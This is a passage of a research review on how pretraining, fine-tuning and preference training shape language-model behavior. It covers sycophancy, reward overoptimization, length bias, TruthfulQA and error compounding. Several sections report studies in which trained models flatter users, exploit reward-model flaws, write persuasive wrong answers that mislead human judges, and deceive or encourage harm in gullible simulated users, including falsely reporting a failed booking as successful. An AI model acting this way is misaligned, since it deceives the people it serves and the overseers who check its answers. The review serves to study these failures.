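The pairs did not obviously reward agreement. An AI judge found that about 6% of both the better and the worse answers agreed with a view the user had expressed. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was labeled better 10.6% of the time. Only 4% of OLMo 3's full set of comparisons were conversations with several turns. Removing the 60,000 examples that seemed most responsible did not reduce sycophancy, so it came from small effects spread across the data.

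This result is still consistent with the formula from Shapira and colleagues. DPO acts as if an answer's reward were the log of the ratio between two probabilities: that the model behind the preferred answers would write it, and that the other model would. Qwen3-32B, which wrote the preferred answers, is much more likely to give way, so giving way gets a high implied reward even if no training example shows it. Their explanation of where the reward gap comes from doesn't fit, because the student model picked up the habit from Qwen3-32B without any rater having to like agreement.

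To test this more widely, Blank and colleagues trained 15 versions of OLMo 3 on answers from different pairs of models. The ratio of the two models' rates of giving way explained 76% of the variation in how often the trained versions gave way. Six other training methods that compare better and worse answers produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO.

They also found that sycophancy dropped slightly after DPO in the official version of Tülu 3, which used comparison data from a pool of models, with GPT judging the answers. When they kept the prompts and starting model but replaced the answers with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, sycophancy more than doubled. Whether DPO increases sycophancy therefore depends heavily on which models' answers it compares.

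### The disagreement about base models

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* that base models are rarely sycophantic, even when the prompt contains a misleading cue. They tested seven kinds of cue, including a user's suggestion, an irrelevant argument and a made-up earlier answer. Four of the five base models followed the cue less than 4% as often as the matching chatbots did. For Llama 3.1, the base model followed it 11 times and the chatbot almost 6,000 times.

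This is hard to reconcile with the results of Yao and colleagues, who tested four of the same model families and found that base models changed their answers more often than chatbots when the prompt contained a claim. One possible reason is that some base models had trouble with the task. Gupta and colleagues counted a question only if the model answered it correctly without the cue and then either kept that answer or switched to the suggested one, which left about 1,400 cases for Mistral's base model and 11,300 for its chatbot. A base model that wrote the same letter every time would appear to resist every cue. Yao and colleagues' base models answered 56% to 71% of the questions on one dataset correctly, so they were clearly doing the task. I trust those results more on this point, but the conflict is unresolved.

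Gupta and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 after each stage of training. The largest change came at SFT, when the rate at which the model followed misleading cues rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7%. Qwen2.5 was the one exception among the base models, following cues more often than its own chatbot. Its developers had used earlier Qwen chatbots to filter its pretraining data and write some of it. This may have contributed, but Gupta and colleagues could not test it.

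Other studies disagree less than they seem to, because they measure different things:

- Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, found that two small models dropped 40.7% and 51.7% of their correct answers after a challenge. Yao and colleagues cite this as evidence about base models. But "base" in that study seems to mean a model before the researchers altered its internal activity, and replies such as "You are absolutely correct to question me!" suggest that the models were chatbots.
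- Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, found a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy after only 0.22% of OLMo 3's pretraining. Adding this pattern to the finished chatbot's activity made it more sycophantic. This shows that pretraining gives a model the means to act like a flatterer, not that the base model flatters anyone unprompted.
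- *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) compares base and instruction-tuned models from six families. Yao and colleagues summarize its main finding as being that instruction tuning makes models firmer rather than harder to influence, which matches their own.

The results of older studies of opinions remain partly unexplained. Perez and colleagues found that large base models agreed with users, while nostalgebraist found almost no such tendency in OpenAI's base models. Yao and colleagues attribute much of the confusion to the difference between claims in a prompt and objections in a conversation. But Perez and colleagues and nostalgebraist both put the user's view in the prompt, so that distinction can't explain why their results differ. The result from Wei and colleagues is easier to explain, because the instruction tuning that increased sycophancy in their PaLM models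 was a form of SFT.

### Which objective explains which behavior

Training to minimize log loss on pretraining text explains why a language model tends to lean toward a claim in its prompt, even without any reward for approval. A tester who finds this tendency in a chatbot therefore learns little about the chatbot's reward.

The model first starts to back down when users object during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), when it learns to imitate example answers. SFT uses the same log loss as pretraining, so the new data is a more likely cause than the objective. In many example conversations, users may object mainly when the assistant has made a mistake, so the best prediction is that the assistant will back down. OLMo 3's comparison data has only a few conversations where users corrected a fact, and in most of them the assistant had made a mistake. This explanation is easy to give after seeing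 the behavior, and nobody has tested it by changing how often objections in the examples are justified.

Approval could also affect SFT indirectly. If the example answers come from a chatbot already shaped by people's preferences, a model that imitates those answers may pick up the chatbot's habits. Blank and colleagues found some support for this when they fine-tuned OLMo 3 on only the preferred answers from its comparison data. Sycophancy rose, but by less than half as much as with DPO. Approval may therefore still contribute to sycophancy that appears after SFT.

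Preference training can amplify or reduce the sycophancy that earlier training stages produced. The modest forecast of amplification holds when raters favor agreement and training optimizes strongly enough for their preferences. But preference training can also increase sycophancy when nobody has rewarded agreement, as in OLMo 3, or decrease it, as in Tülu 3. Predicting the direction requires knowing about the comparison data as well as the objective.

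Most of this evidence concerns factual answers, whereas the GPT-4o update was notorious for praise and emotional validation. Blank and colleagues cite research that found separate internal patterns for agreement and flattery, so the two may have different causes. Reward for approval remains the most plausible explanation of GPT-4o's flattery, because users can enjoy praise without holding a false belief for the model to endorse. None of these experiments measured how flattery changes between training stages.

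## Answers that please judges without being better

An answer can win more approval than it deserves by agreeing with the user, and may also do so by being longer, more confident or more persuasive. Goodhart's law, which is named after the economist Charles Goodhart and is much older than language models, predicts all of these effects. It holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Preference training makes a reward model's score the target, so training should improve the answers at first, but later raise the score without improving them, or even while making them worse. Researchers call this reward overoptimization.

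### A reward model in the role of the judge

To observe overoptimization, researchers have to measure real quality many times during training, and paying people to do this is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model instead. Their gold reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth, was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They used it to label pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a language model's answers for a proxy's score and used the gold score to check whether the answers had improved.

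They optimized with best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers and leaves the language model unchanged, and with ordinary reinforcement learning. In both cases, they measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities of the answers have moved from those of the starting model. For best-of-n, it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats when n is 1,000.

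As optimization increased, the proxy score kept rising, while the average gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold scores:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

The starting model has a score of zero. α describes how quickly the answers improve at first, and β describes how quickly the improvement wears off. Both have to be estimated from data for each proxy.

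The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. That happens at d = α/2β, where the gold score is α²/4β. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the peak is at d = 2:

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 150 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| About 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| About 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

In this example, choosing from 22,000 answers is no better than choosing from six, and choosing from 24 million is no better than taking the first answer. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady progress.

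The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), which is about 2.7 if α is 1 and β is 0.5. The distances for the two methods aren't comparable, because reinforcement learning moves a model much further for the same improvement.

Individual results vary a lot around the averages. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy scored "A sponge" highest among ten answers. Among 100 answers, its top score went to a description of a tornado, which had a much lower gold score. Among 30,000, it went to a definition of a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge, so the gold model's scores are evidently flawed too. The experiment measures the gap between two reward models, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the gap between a reward model and what people want.

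### How well the curves forecast new results

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had tried no more than 1,000 answers per question. They then tried up to 60,000, a distance of about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the gold scores accurately. This is one of the few cases where researchers fixed a quantitative forecast before collecting the data. The reinforcement learning formula also extrapolated from small distances to larger ones, but they chose it after seeing the results at the larger distances.

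The researchers could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, which rose faster than their fitted curves predicted. They could therefore forecast the quality of the answers more accurately than they could forecast the score they were optimizing.

Goodhart's law alone does not imply that quality will fall. Suppose a proxy's score is the true quality plus random noise, both follow a bell curve, and the noise is independent of the quality. Selecting for a high score then selects partly for lucky noise, and the expected share of the gain that is real is:

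variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in the score is a real gain in quality. More optimization always improves quality, but by less than the score rises. Quality falls only if the proxy's errors get worse as the answers become more unusual, which Gao and colleagues think mostly explains the decline. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the proxy's training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after it stops helping.

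The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model did not improve the gold score for a given amount of drift. It had about the same effect on that score as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Training without a separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve.

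More comparison data raises the peak, but Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for how much. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive one by treating optimization as a search for the best of many random candidates with a limited number of comparisons. The possible improvement is then roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence or of ln M, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons. With 300,000 comparisons, optimizing beyond about 13 nats should not help, even if every comparison is relevant to the prompt.

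Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With noise-free labels, it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak quality. Returns diminish sharply, since 500 times as much data increases √ln M by only 40%. They have not yet tested the rule with human preferences or by training a language model on the reward.

### Longer answers

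Early users of RLHF noticed that it made answers longer, but mostly dismissed this as a side effect. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues asked how much of the improvement in reward came from length alone. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of comparisons: human ratings of answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers (Stack), and synthetic preferences between chatbot replies (RLCD). They then grouped the answers by length and, within each group, compared the rewards of answers from before and after training.

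They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. The last two columns show how often language-model judges preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's:

| Data | Average tokens before and after RLHF | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate with the usual reward | Win rate with the length reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
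| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

A reward based only on length worked about as well as a reward model trained on thousands of preferences. The judges may favor long answers, but that can't fully explain the result. The longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of the time on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, although these answers were longer than those from the model trained on length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that training for length under the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model also made the answers more descriptive, so some of the extra words may have been useful.

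The researchers traced the problem to the reward models. In the training comparisons, the preferred answer was the longer one only 56% to 63% of the time, but among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward was between 0.55 and 0.72. The reward models had amplified a slight tendency, apparently because length is easier to learn than many other differences between answers. When they balanced the WebGPT comparisons by length, the correlation disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

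*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) lists more features of this kind, including unnecessary jargon, bullet points where prose would be better, and vague answers that touch on many things without addressing the question.

Developers have since trained reward models to stop favoring length, and some models have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had five reward models choose between a wrong and a correct answer to a school math problem. The correct answer was either concise or padded to more than twice the length. An older model chose the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several of the newest models chose it less often when it was padded, so they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

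All five were also biased against uncertainty. When both answers were wrong, they chose the one stated directly over the one that began with "I'm not entirely sure". When a correct answer was hedged, they chose it over a wrong one 22.6% less often on average. Fein and colleagues found weaker biases for or against the writing styles of particular language models, with correlations of about 0.1 on average and up to 0.4 in individual cases.

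### Persuasive wrong answers

People can usually tell when an answer is padded, but they may not notice when it is wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether preference training makes wrong answers harder to detect. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In a programming task, it wrote code to solve a problem.

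The reading task used two reward models, one trained on ratings of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, where users compare chatbots. For programming, the model earned a reward if its code passed the two easiest tests, which imitated the few simple checks that people tended to run. A program was correct only if it passed all the tests, of which there were 34 on average.

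They then hired 35 people with experience of reading and answering questions and ten students who could program. The readers had three minutes per answer and the programmers had ten. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
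|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were correct. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares how convincing the mistakes were. With the task-specific reward, the judges were wrong more than half the time. They were still putting in the effort, since the readers used all of their time and the programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often.

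A serious problem with the reading experiment weakens this apparently strong support for the prediction. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the experiment's code cut off most of each passage. In their full post for ICLR, the machine learning conference that published the original paper, they estimate that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the passage, so they could score an argument only on how good it sounded. About a third of the programming prompts were also cut short.

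The critics reran the reading task with the general reward, using a newer Llama model and giving both it and the reward model the whole story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they removed the text again and changed nothing else, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text explains most of that difference. But accuracy had fallen as the reward rose in their reproduction of the original experiment, so the choice of model or prompt must have mattered too.

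Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human tests or rerun the other two settings. The finding that people accepted more wrong answers after training still stands, but in the reading task the model was trained on a reward that could not depend on the truth. The original lead author told them that the limited information was deliberate, because human judges often lack the full text too, but the paper doesn't mention it. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about ordinary RLHF. It better fits the narrower forecast that if a judge can't check whether an answer is correct, training will improve whatever the judge can assess.

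### Training on users' ratings

Chandna and colleagues accept that rewards based on users' feedback have led models to mislead people in practice. When the ratings come from users rather than paid raters, the model usually has some information about the person rating it, so it can learn to treat people differently according to what each of them rewards.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this about five months before the GPT-4o update. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users, played by other language models, in four kinds of conversation:

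| Conversation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-like chat wants to do something harmful | Encourage it |
| A booking fails without the user seeing the error | Report that it succeeded |
| A user is unsure about trying something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks |
| A user asks a political question | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The starting model had been through safety training and rarely did most of these things. The harmful behavior appeared after a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

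At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful answers. In a further test of the therapy-like chats, only 2% did, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. This follows directly from the reward, because a single policy would have lost approval from one group. The targeting also appeared when the groups differed in ways other than gullibility.

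Harm this rare is hard to find. If a model misbehaves with only 2% of users, a tester who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing no misbehavior. Scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no different from those of the original model.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when safety data made up three-quarters of the mix. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the false reports of success, but the trained model began to discourage users from booking at all.

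Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their setup is artificial. No real person rated anything, and the researchers chose situations where they expected trouble. They call one setting unrealistic because users who took the harmful advice always had a good experience. The study shows that a model can find and exploit a small group of users if their ratings reward it for doing so. It doesn't estimate how many real users rate answers this way, or how often a developer's other rewards would prevent the harm.

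### Predicting which weakness a model will exploit

The general forecast came well before these experiments, but it did not specify what form the problem would take. Gao and colleagues used length as an example of something a proxy might overvalue, but they had already seen optimized models write answers that were too long. Persuasion is a better example of a real prediction. Wen and colleagues cite earlier arguments for expecting it, including a 2019 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, but theirs is the experiment with the missing text.

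The training objective gives a reason to expect a model to exploit errors in its reward, but those errors depend on the comparison data and how the reward model learned from it. Reward models trained for the same purpose have favored long answers in one case and short ones in another. Someone who predicted in 2023 that chatbots would keep getting wordier would have been relying on a bias in the reward models of the time.

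Correcting one error can also expose another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a modern reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token. They compared runs with no penalty to runs with the largest one:

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
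| Accuracy on open-ended trivia | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only accuracy and length would have considered the penalty a success. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the penalty led training to make answers more confident instead of longer. That is plausible, but expressions of doubt also take up tokens, so the penalty may have removed some of them directly, regardless of how the reward model scored them.

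Fein and colleagues had already found that the same reward model preferred direct answers to hedged ones. Training with this reward model and no length penalty left stated confidence at its original level, although this bias might have suggested a rise. The bias alone was therefore not enough to predict the result.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably show whether a correction has removed a bias or replaced it with another, because optimization leads the model to answers outside that set. They recommend trying best-of-n sampling or a short training run, then checking the answers for length, confidence and sycophancy as well as accuracy. A developer who does this discovers by observation which weakness the model exploits, and can still miss any that the checks don't cover.

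## Predictions from the objective that failed or expired

Most of the predictions described so far came at least partly true. This would mean little if researchers had made many others from the same objectives and everyone had forgotten the ones that failed. The best-known failures include a forecast about misconceptions that held for the models of 2021 but not for later ones, an argument that long answers inevitably go wrong, and a sound result about planning that people have applied too broadly.

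### Imitating human misconceptions

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, gave two reasons a language model might answer falsely. It may not have learned its training text well enough, as when GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123 (the correct answer is 152,643). Or the training text may make the false answer likely, which they call an imitative falsehood. Models repeat misconceptions because they are common in the training text, unlike individual birthdays, which models invent because each one is rare there.

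Larger models fit their training text more closely, so Lin and colleagues expected them to make fewer mistakes like the multiplication error but produce more imitative falsehoods. Researchers use the term "inverse scaling" for cases where larger models do worse.

To test this, the researchers wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. The questions covered 38 categories, such as health, law and conspiracy theories. The researchers tried their first questions on the largest GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model. The models answered in full sentences, and the researchers judged the answers. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "I have no comment" was truthful but not informative.

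| GPT-3 parameters | Truthful | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37% | 73% | 14% |
| 1.3 billion | 32% | 86% | 19% |
| 6.7 billion | 24% | 96% | 19% |
| 175 billion | 20% | 98% | 18% |

When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model replied that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest said you will have seven years of bad luck. In the GPT-Neo/J family, truthfulness fell from 44% for the smallest model to 27% for the largest. A person with Internet access was truthful 94% of the time.

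The last column makes the result less striking. The smallest GPT-3 was more truthful largely because it often gave uninformative answers, and the share of answers that were both true and informative did not fall as size increased. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where vague answers could not improve the score.

Using the largest GPT-3 to filter the questions also made that model look worse than the others. On the 380 unfiltered questions, GPT-3's average truth score still fell from 0.38 for the smallest model to 0.26 for the second largest, but rose to 0.28 for the largest.

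The best evidence that misconceptions caused the errors came from control questions. Lin and colleagues made these by changing one to three words in each original question, which kept its form but turned it into ordinary trivia or common sense. Larger models did better on the control questions, so odd phrasing can't explain why they did worse on the originals.

### How the trend changed

Lin and colleagues thought a model five times the size of GPT-3 was unlikely to do dramatically better. They thought prompts and training objectives other than imitation were more promising.

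The hope that further training would make models more truthful has held up fairly well, though post-training does not always help. OpenAI reports that the GPT-4 base model did only slightly better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3.5, but improved greatly after RLHF. OpenAI did not check its post-training data for the benchmark's questions. But *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) reports that accuracy on the multiple-choice version fell in the models it covers, mostly during supervised fine-tuning.

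A prompt that encouraged truthfulness raised the largest GPT-3's share of truthful answers from 20% to 58%, but the share that were both true and informative rose only from 18% to 21%.

The forecast about size began to fail within months. In an appendix on newer models, Lin and colleagues report that accuracy rose again among the largest versions of InstructGPT, Anthropic's model and Google DeepMind's Gopher. The improvement was slow. Extending InstructGPT's trend in a straight line gave a score of only 48% at 10²⁰ parameters, hundreds of millions of times the size of GPT-3. Lin and colleagues expected faster progress in practice.

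By the time of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most capable models often had the highest scores. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, by the benchmark's creators, reports that the inverse trend no longer holds even for base models. Chatbots still score much higher than base models of similar general ability, which suggests that post-training improves scores in ways that size alone does not.

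Recent TruthfulQA scores call for some caution. *Judging by the cover*, an audit from September 2026, describes a simple classifier that tells the benchmark's true answers from its false ones 68.9% of the time without using the question, from features such as length and hedging. A quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones, so a model could score above chance just by preferring answers that begin with "No".

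Nobody has established why the trend reversed in base models, but the original argument left out the corrections that appear on the Internet alongside misconceptions. One of the questions is whether coughing can effectively stop a heart attack, and the source for the correct answer is a Cleveland Clinic page whose address contains almost the same question. If this question appears mostly in articles that debunk the idea, the best prediction of the next words is the correct answer. A weak predictor might associate coughing with heart attacks, while a stronger one might also recognize that it is continuing such an article. This explanation starts from log loss, as the original forecast did, but leads to the opposite conclusion.

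### Other tasks on which larger models did worse

The Inverse Scaling Prize invited researchers to find more tasks on which larger models do worse, partly because such tasks can expose flaws in a training objective. The contest tested the eleven winning entries on models with up to 280 billion parameters.

Wei, Kim and colleagues (*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, 2022) ran the same tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. Performance still fell steadily with size on only four tasks. It fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on one. Adding a single worked example to the prompt ended the steady decline on those four tasks.

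The researchers suggest that these tasks contain a distractor, an easier task that leads to the wrong answer. One prompt asks for the first digit of 998+109 and tells the model to treat the expression as text rather than compute it, so the correct answer is 9. On this account, a small model can neither follow the instruction nor do the sum, so it guesses. A larger model adds the numbers, gets 1107, and answers 1. An even larger one might follow the instruction. The researchers did not test this explanation, and on several tasks the largest PaLM model was still no better than the smallest.

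GPT-4 reversed the trend on another of the prize tasks, Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a bet was worth making regardless of how it turned out. OpenAI's GPT-4 report gives this as an example of a capability that is hard to predict. The same report describes how OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss from much smaller training runs.

*Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out that trends can also reverse for the worse, so improvement with size may not last. Some individual questions still show inverse scaling. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 of 1,485 benchmark problems on which models with up to 10 billion parameters did better than models with at least 70 billion. The small models averaged 66% on these problems and the large ones 42%. The gap probably overstates the real difference, because selecting problems on which small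 models did better includes some where they were just lucky.

### The argument that errors compound

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that models that write one token at a time are doomed because their errors accumulate. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes the formula from one of his slides:

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

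Here e is the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, and n is the number of tokens.

| Length of answer | Chance of no errors if e is 1% | Chance of no errors if e is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 37% | 99% |
| 500 tokens | 0.7% | 95% |
| 10,000 tokens | Practically zero | 37% |

Reducing the error rate postpones the decline, but at any fixed rate a long enough answer will almost certainly contain an error. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether real systems meet its assumptions. The formula assumes that errors are permanent and that they are independent, so a mistake in one place doesn't affect the chance of a mistake elsewhere.

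*Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that the slide explicitly states the assumption of independence, and that LeCun called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. The assumption greatly affects how many answers are predicted to be free of errors. At an error rate of 1%, a 500-token answer contains five errors on average. If errors are independent, only 0.7% of such answers will have none. But if errors come in bursts of 50, each following one bad decision by the model, 90% of answers will have none at the same average error rate.

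Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, also argue that some tokens matter far more than others. They cite a finding that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context, and they separate the error rate for these key tokens from the rate for the rest:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here k is the number of key tokens. If 45 of 500 tokens are key and the model gets 1% of those wrong but none of the others, the chance of a flawless answer is 64%, compared with 0.7% if it gets 1% of all tokens wrong. If key tokens remain 9% of the text, the chance still declines with length, though more slowly, and falls to about 1% at 5,000 tokens. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, but they acknowledge that nobody has measured all the quantities in their formula on one benchmark.

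In another theoretical treatment, *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), the damage from an error depends on how strongly earlier tokens affect later ones. Errors should then spread further in a poem, where everything has to fit together, than in code that depends mainly on nearby lines.

The assumption that errors are permanent is the more serious problem. The writer Gwern objected to it in the discussion of *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*. A model that works through a problem in writing can reach a wrong answer and then correct it, so its chance of ending up wrong can fall as the text gets longer.

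The ability to correct mistakes makes a large difference over a long text. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each token when it is on the right track, and a 10% chance of recovering at each token when it isn't. In the long run, it will be on the right track 0.10/(0.01 + 0.10), or 91%, of the time, whether it writes 500 tokens or 50,000. The text will contain mistakes, but most of the time they won't affect the final answer.

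The training objective gives some reason to worry that a model won't recover from its own mistakes. In pretraining, the model always predicts the next token of a text that somebody else wrote, so it gets no practice at continuing after a mistake of its own. Reinforcement learning provides that practice because the model writes the whole answer itself, but an argument based on pretraining alone leaves this out.

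Formal mathematics is a hard test of the forecast, because a proof checker rejects any proof with an invalid step. In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, along with a version in the proof-checking language Lean. The proof shows that mistakes along the way need not ruin a long result. It doesn't show that OpenAI's models rarely make mistakes, because a system that writes proofs can discard failed attempts and repair faulty steps.

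LeCun still regards language models as essentially a dead end, according to Brown University (2026), and is building systems that learn from images, video and other kinds of data. His view doesn't depend on the formula, so the formula's failure doesn't refute it.

### A puzzle that next-token training fails to teach

The compounding argument takes for granted that training produces a fairly accurate next-token predictor and concerns only what happens when the model generates text. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, asked whether the training itself could fail. In their puzzle, several paths lead out from a central point like the arms of a star. The model receives all the connections in random order, along with the numbers of the center and of the end of one path, and has to write out that path. For example:

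- **Connections:** 20→5, 7→3, 12→40, 7→20, 3→12, 5→31
- **Center:** 7
- **Goal:** 31
- **Answer:** 7, 20, 5, 31

Only the first step is difficult, because both 3 and 20 follow 7. The simplest way to choose is to work backward from the goal, 31, to 5 and then to 20, since only one connection leads to each point.

During training, however, the model always receives the correct earlier tokens, which is called teacher forcing. When it predicts 5, the answer so far is "7, 20", so it only needs to find the connection that starts with 20. This shortcut works for every step after the first. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

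Once the model has learned the shortcut, the later steps teach it nothing about planning. It could still learn from the first step, but predicting that step correctly requires tracing the whole path backward without outputting any intermediate steps. A model that has learned part of this procedure still picks the wrong path about as often as before, so the loss provides little signal for learning the rest.

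The researchers trained two Transformers and a model with a different architecture, Mamba, on 200,000 puzzles of each shape. On all but the hardest shape, the models learned to solve their training puzzles. On new puzzles of the same shape, they did about as well as if they had picked a path at random. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-2 Large, the biggest model they tested, with path lengths that include the center:

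| Puzzle | Random choice | Standard training | Earlier tokens hidden | Answer reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of 5 points | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 5 paths of 5 points | 20% | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 paths of 5 points | 10% | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 paths of 5 points | 5% | 3.5% | 0% | 99.9% |
| 2 paths of 20 points | 50% | 49.2% | 0% | 99.9% |

The last two columns show the results of two changes to the training, both of which kept log loss. The first replaced the correct earlier tokens with meaningless placeholders, which made the shortcut impossible. The second had the model write the path backward from the goal, so each step had only one option. Hiding the earlier tokens often made the task too hard to learn, and it worked for only one of the two smaller models, on the easiest puzzle.

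Bachmann and Nagarajan also checked that the models were using the shortcut. When they supplied a random first step, the models followed that path to its end more than 95% of the time, except on puzzles with 20 paths. When they supplied the correct first step, a small Transformer stayed highly accurate even on paths of length 40. Its chance of a flawless answer fell exponentially with length, as in LeCun's formula, but the error rate was so low that accuracy barely dropped.

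This is a strong result for a prediction from the objective because the researchers specified a mechanism, changed the part of the training it depends on, and saw the failure disappear. Lack of practice can't explain the failure, because the models trained on many thousands of examples of exactly this task.

Its scope is narrow, though. Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test very large models, and they acknowledge that a model might solve the puzzle if its earlier training had included step-by-step pathfinding. A chatbot that can write a chain of thought could also write the path backward and then reverse it. Bachmann and Nagarajan speculate that a model trained only on finished stories would have the same problem, introducing arbitrary twists and then forcing an explanation, but they did not test this.

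### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Some critics claim more broadly that next-token predictors cannot plan, only improvise. Bachmann and Nagarajan reject the simplest version of this claim. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. A good enough next-token predictor could therefore reproduce any distribution of texts, including carefully planned ones. Whether training produces such a predictor is a separate question.

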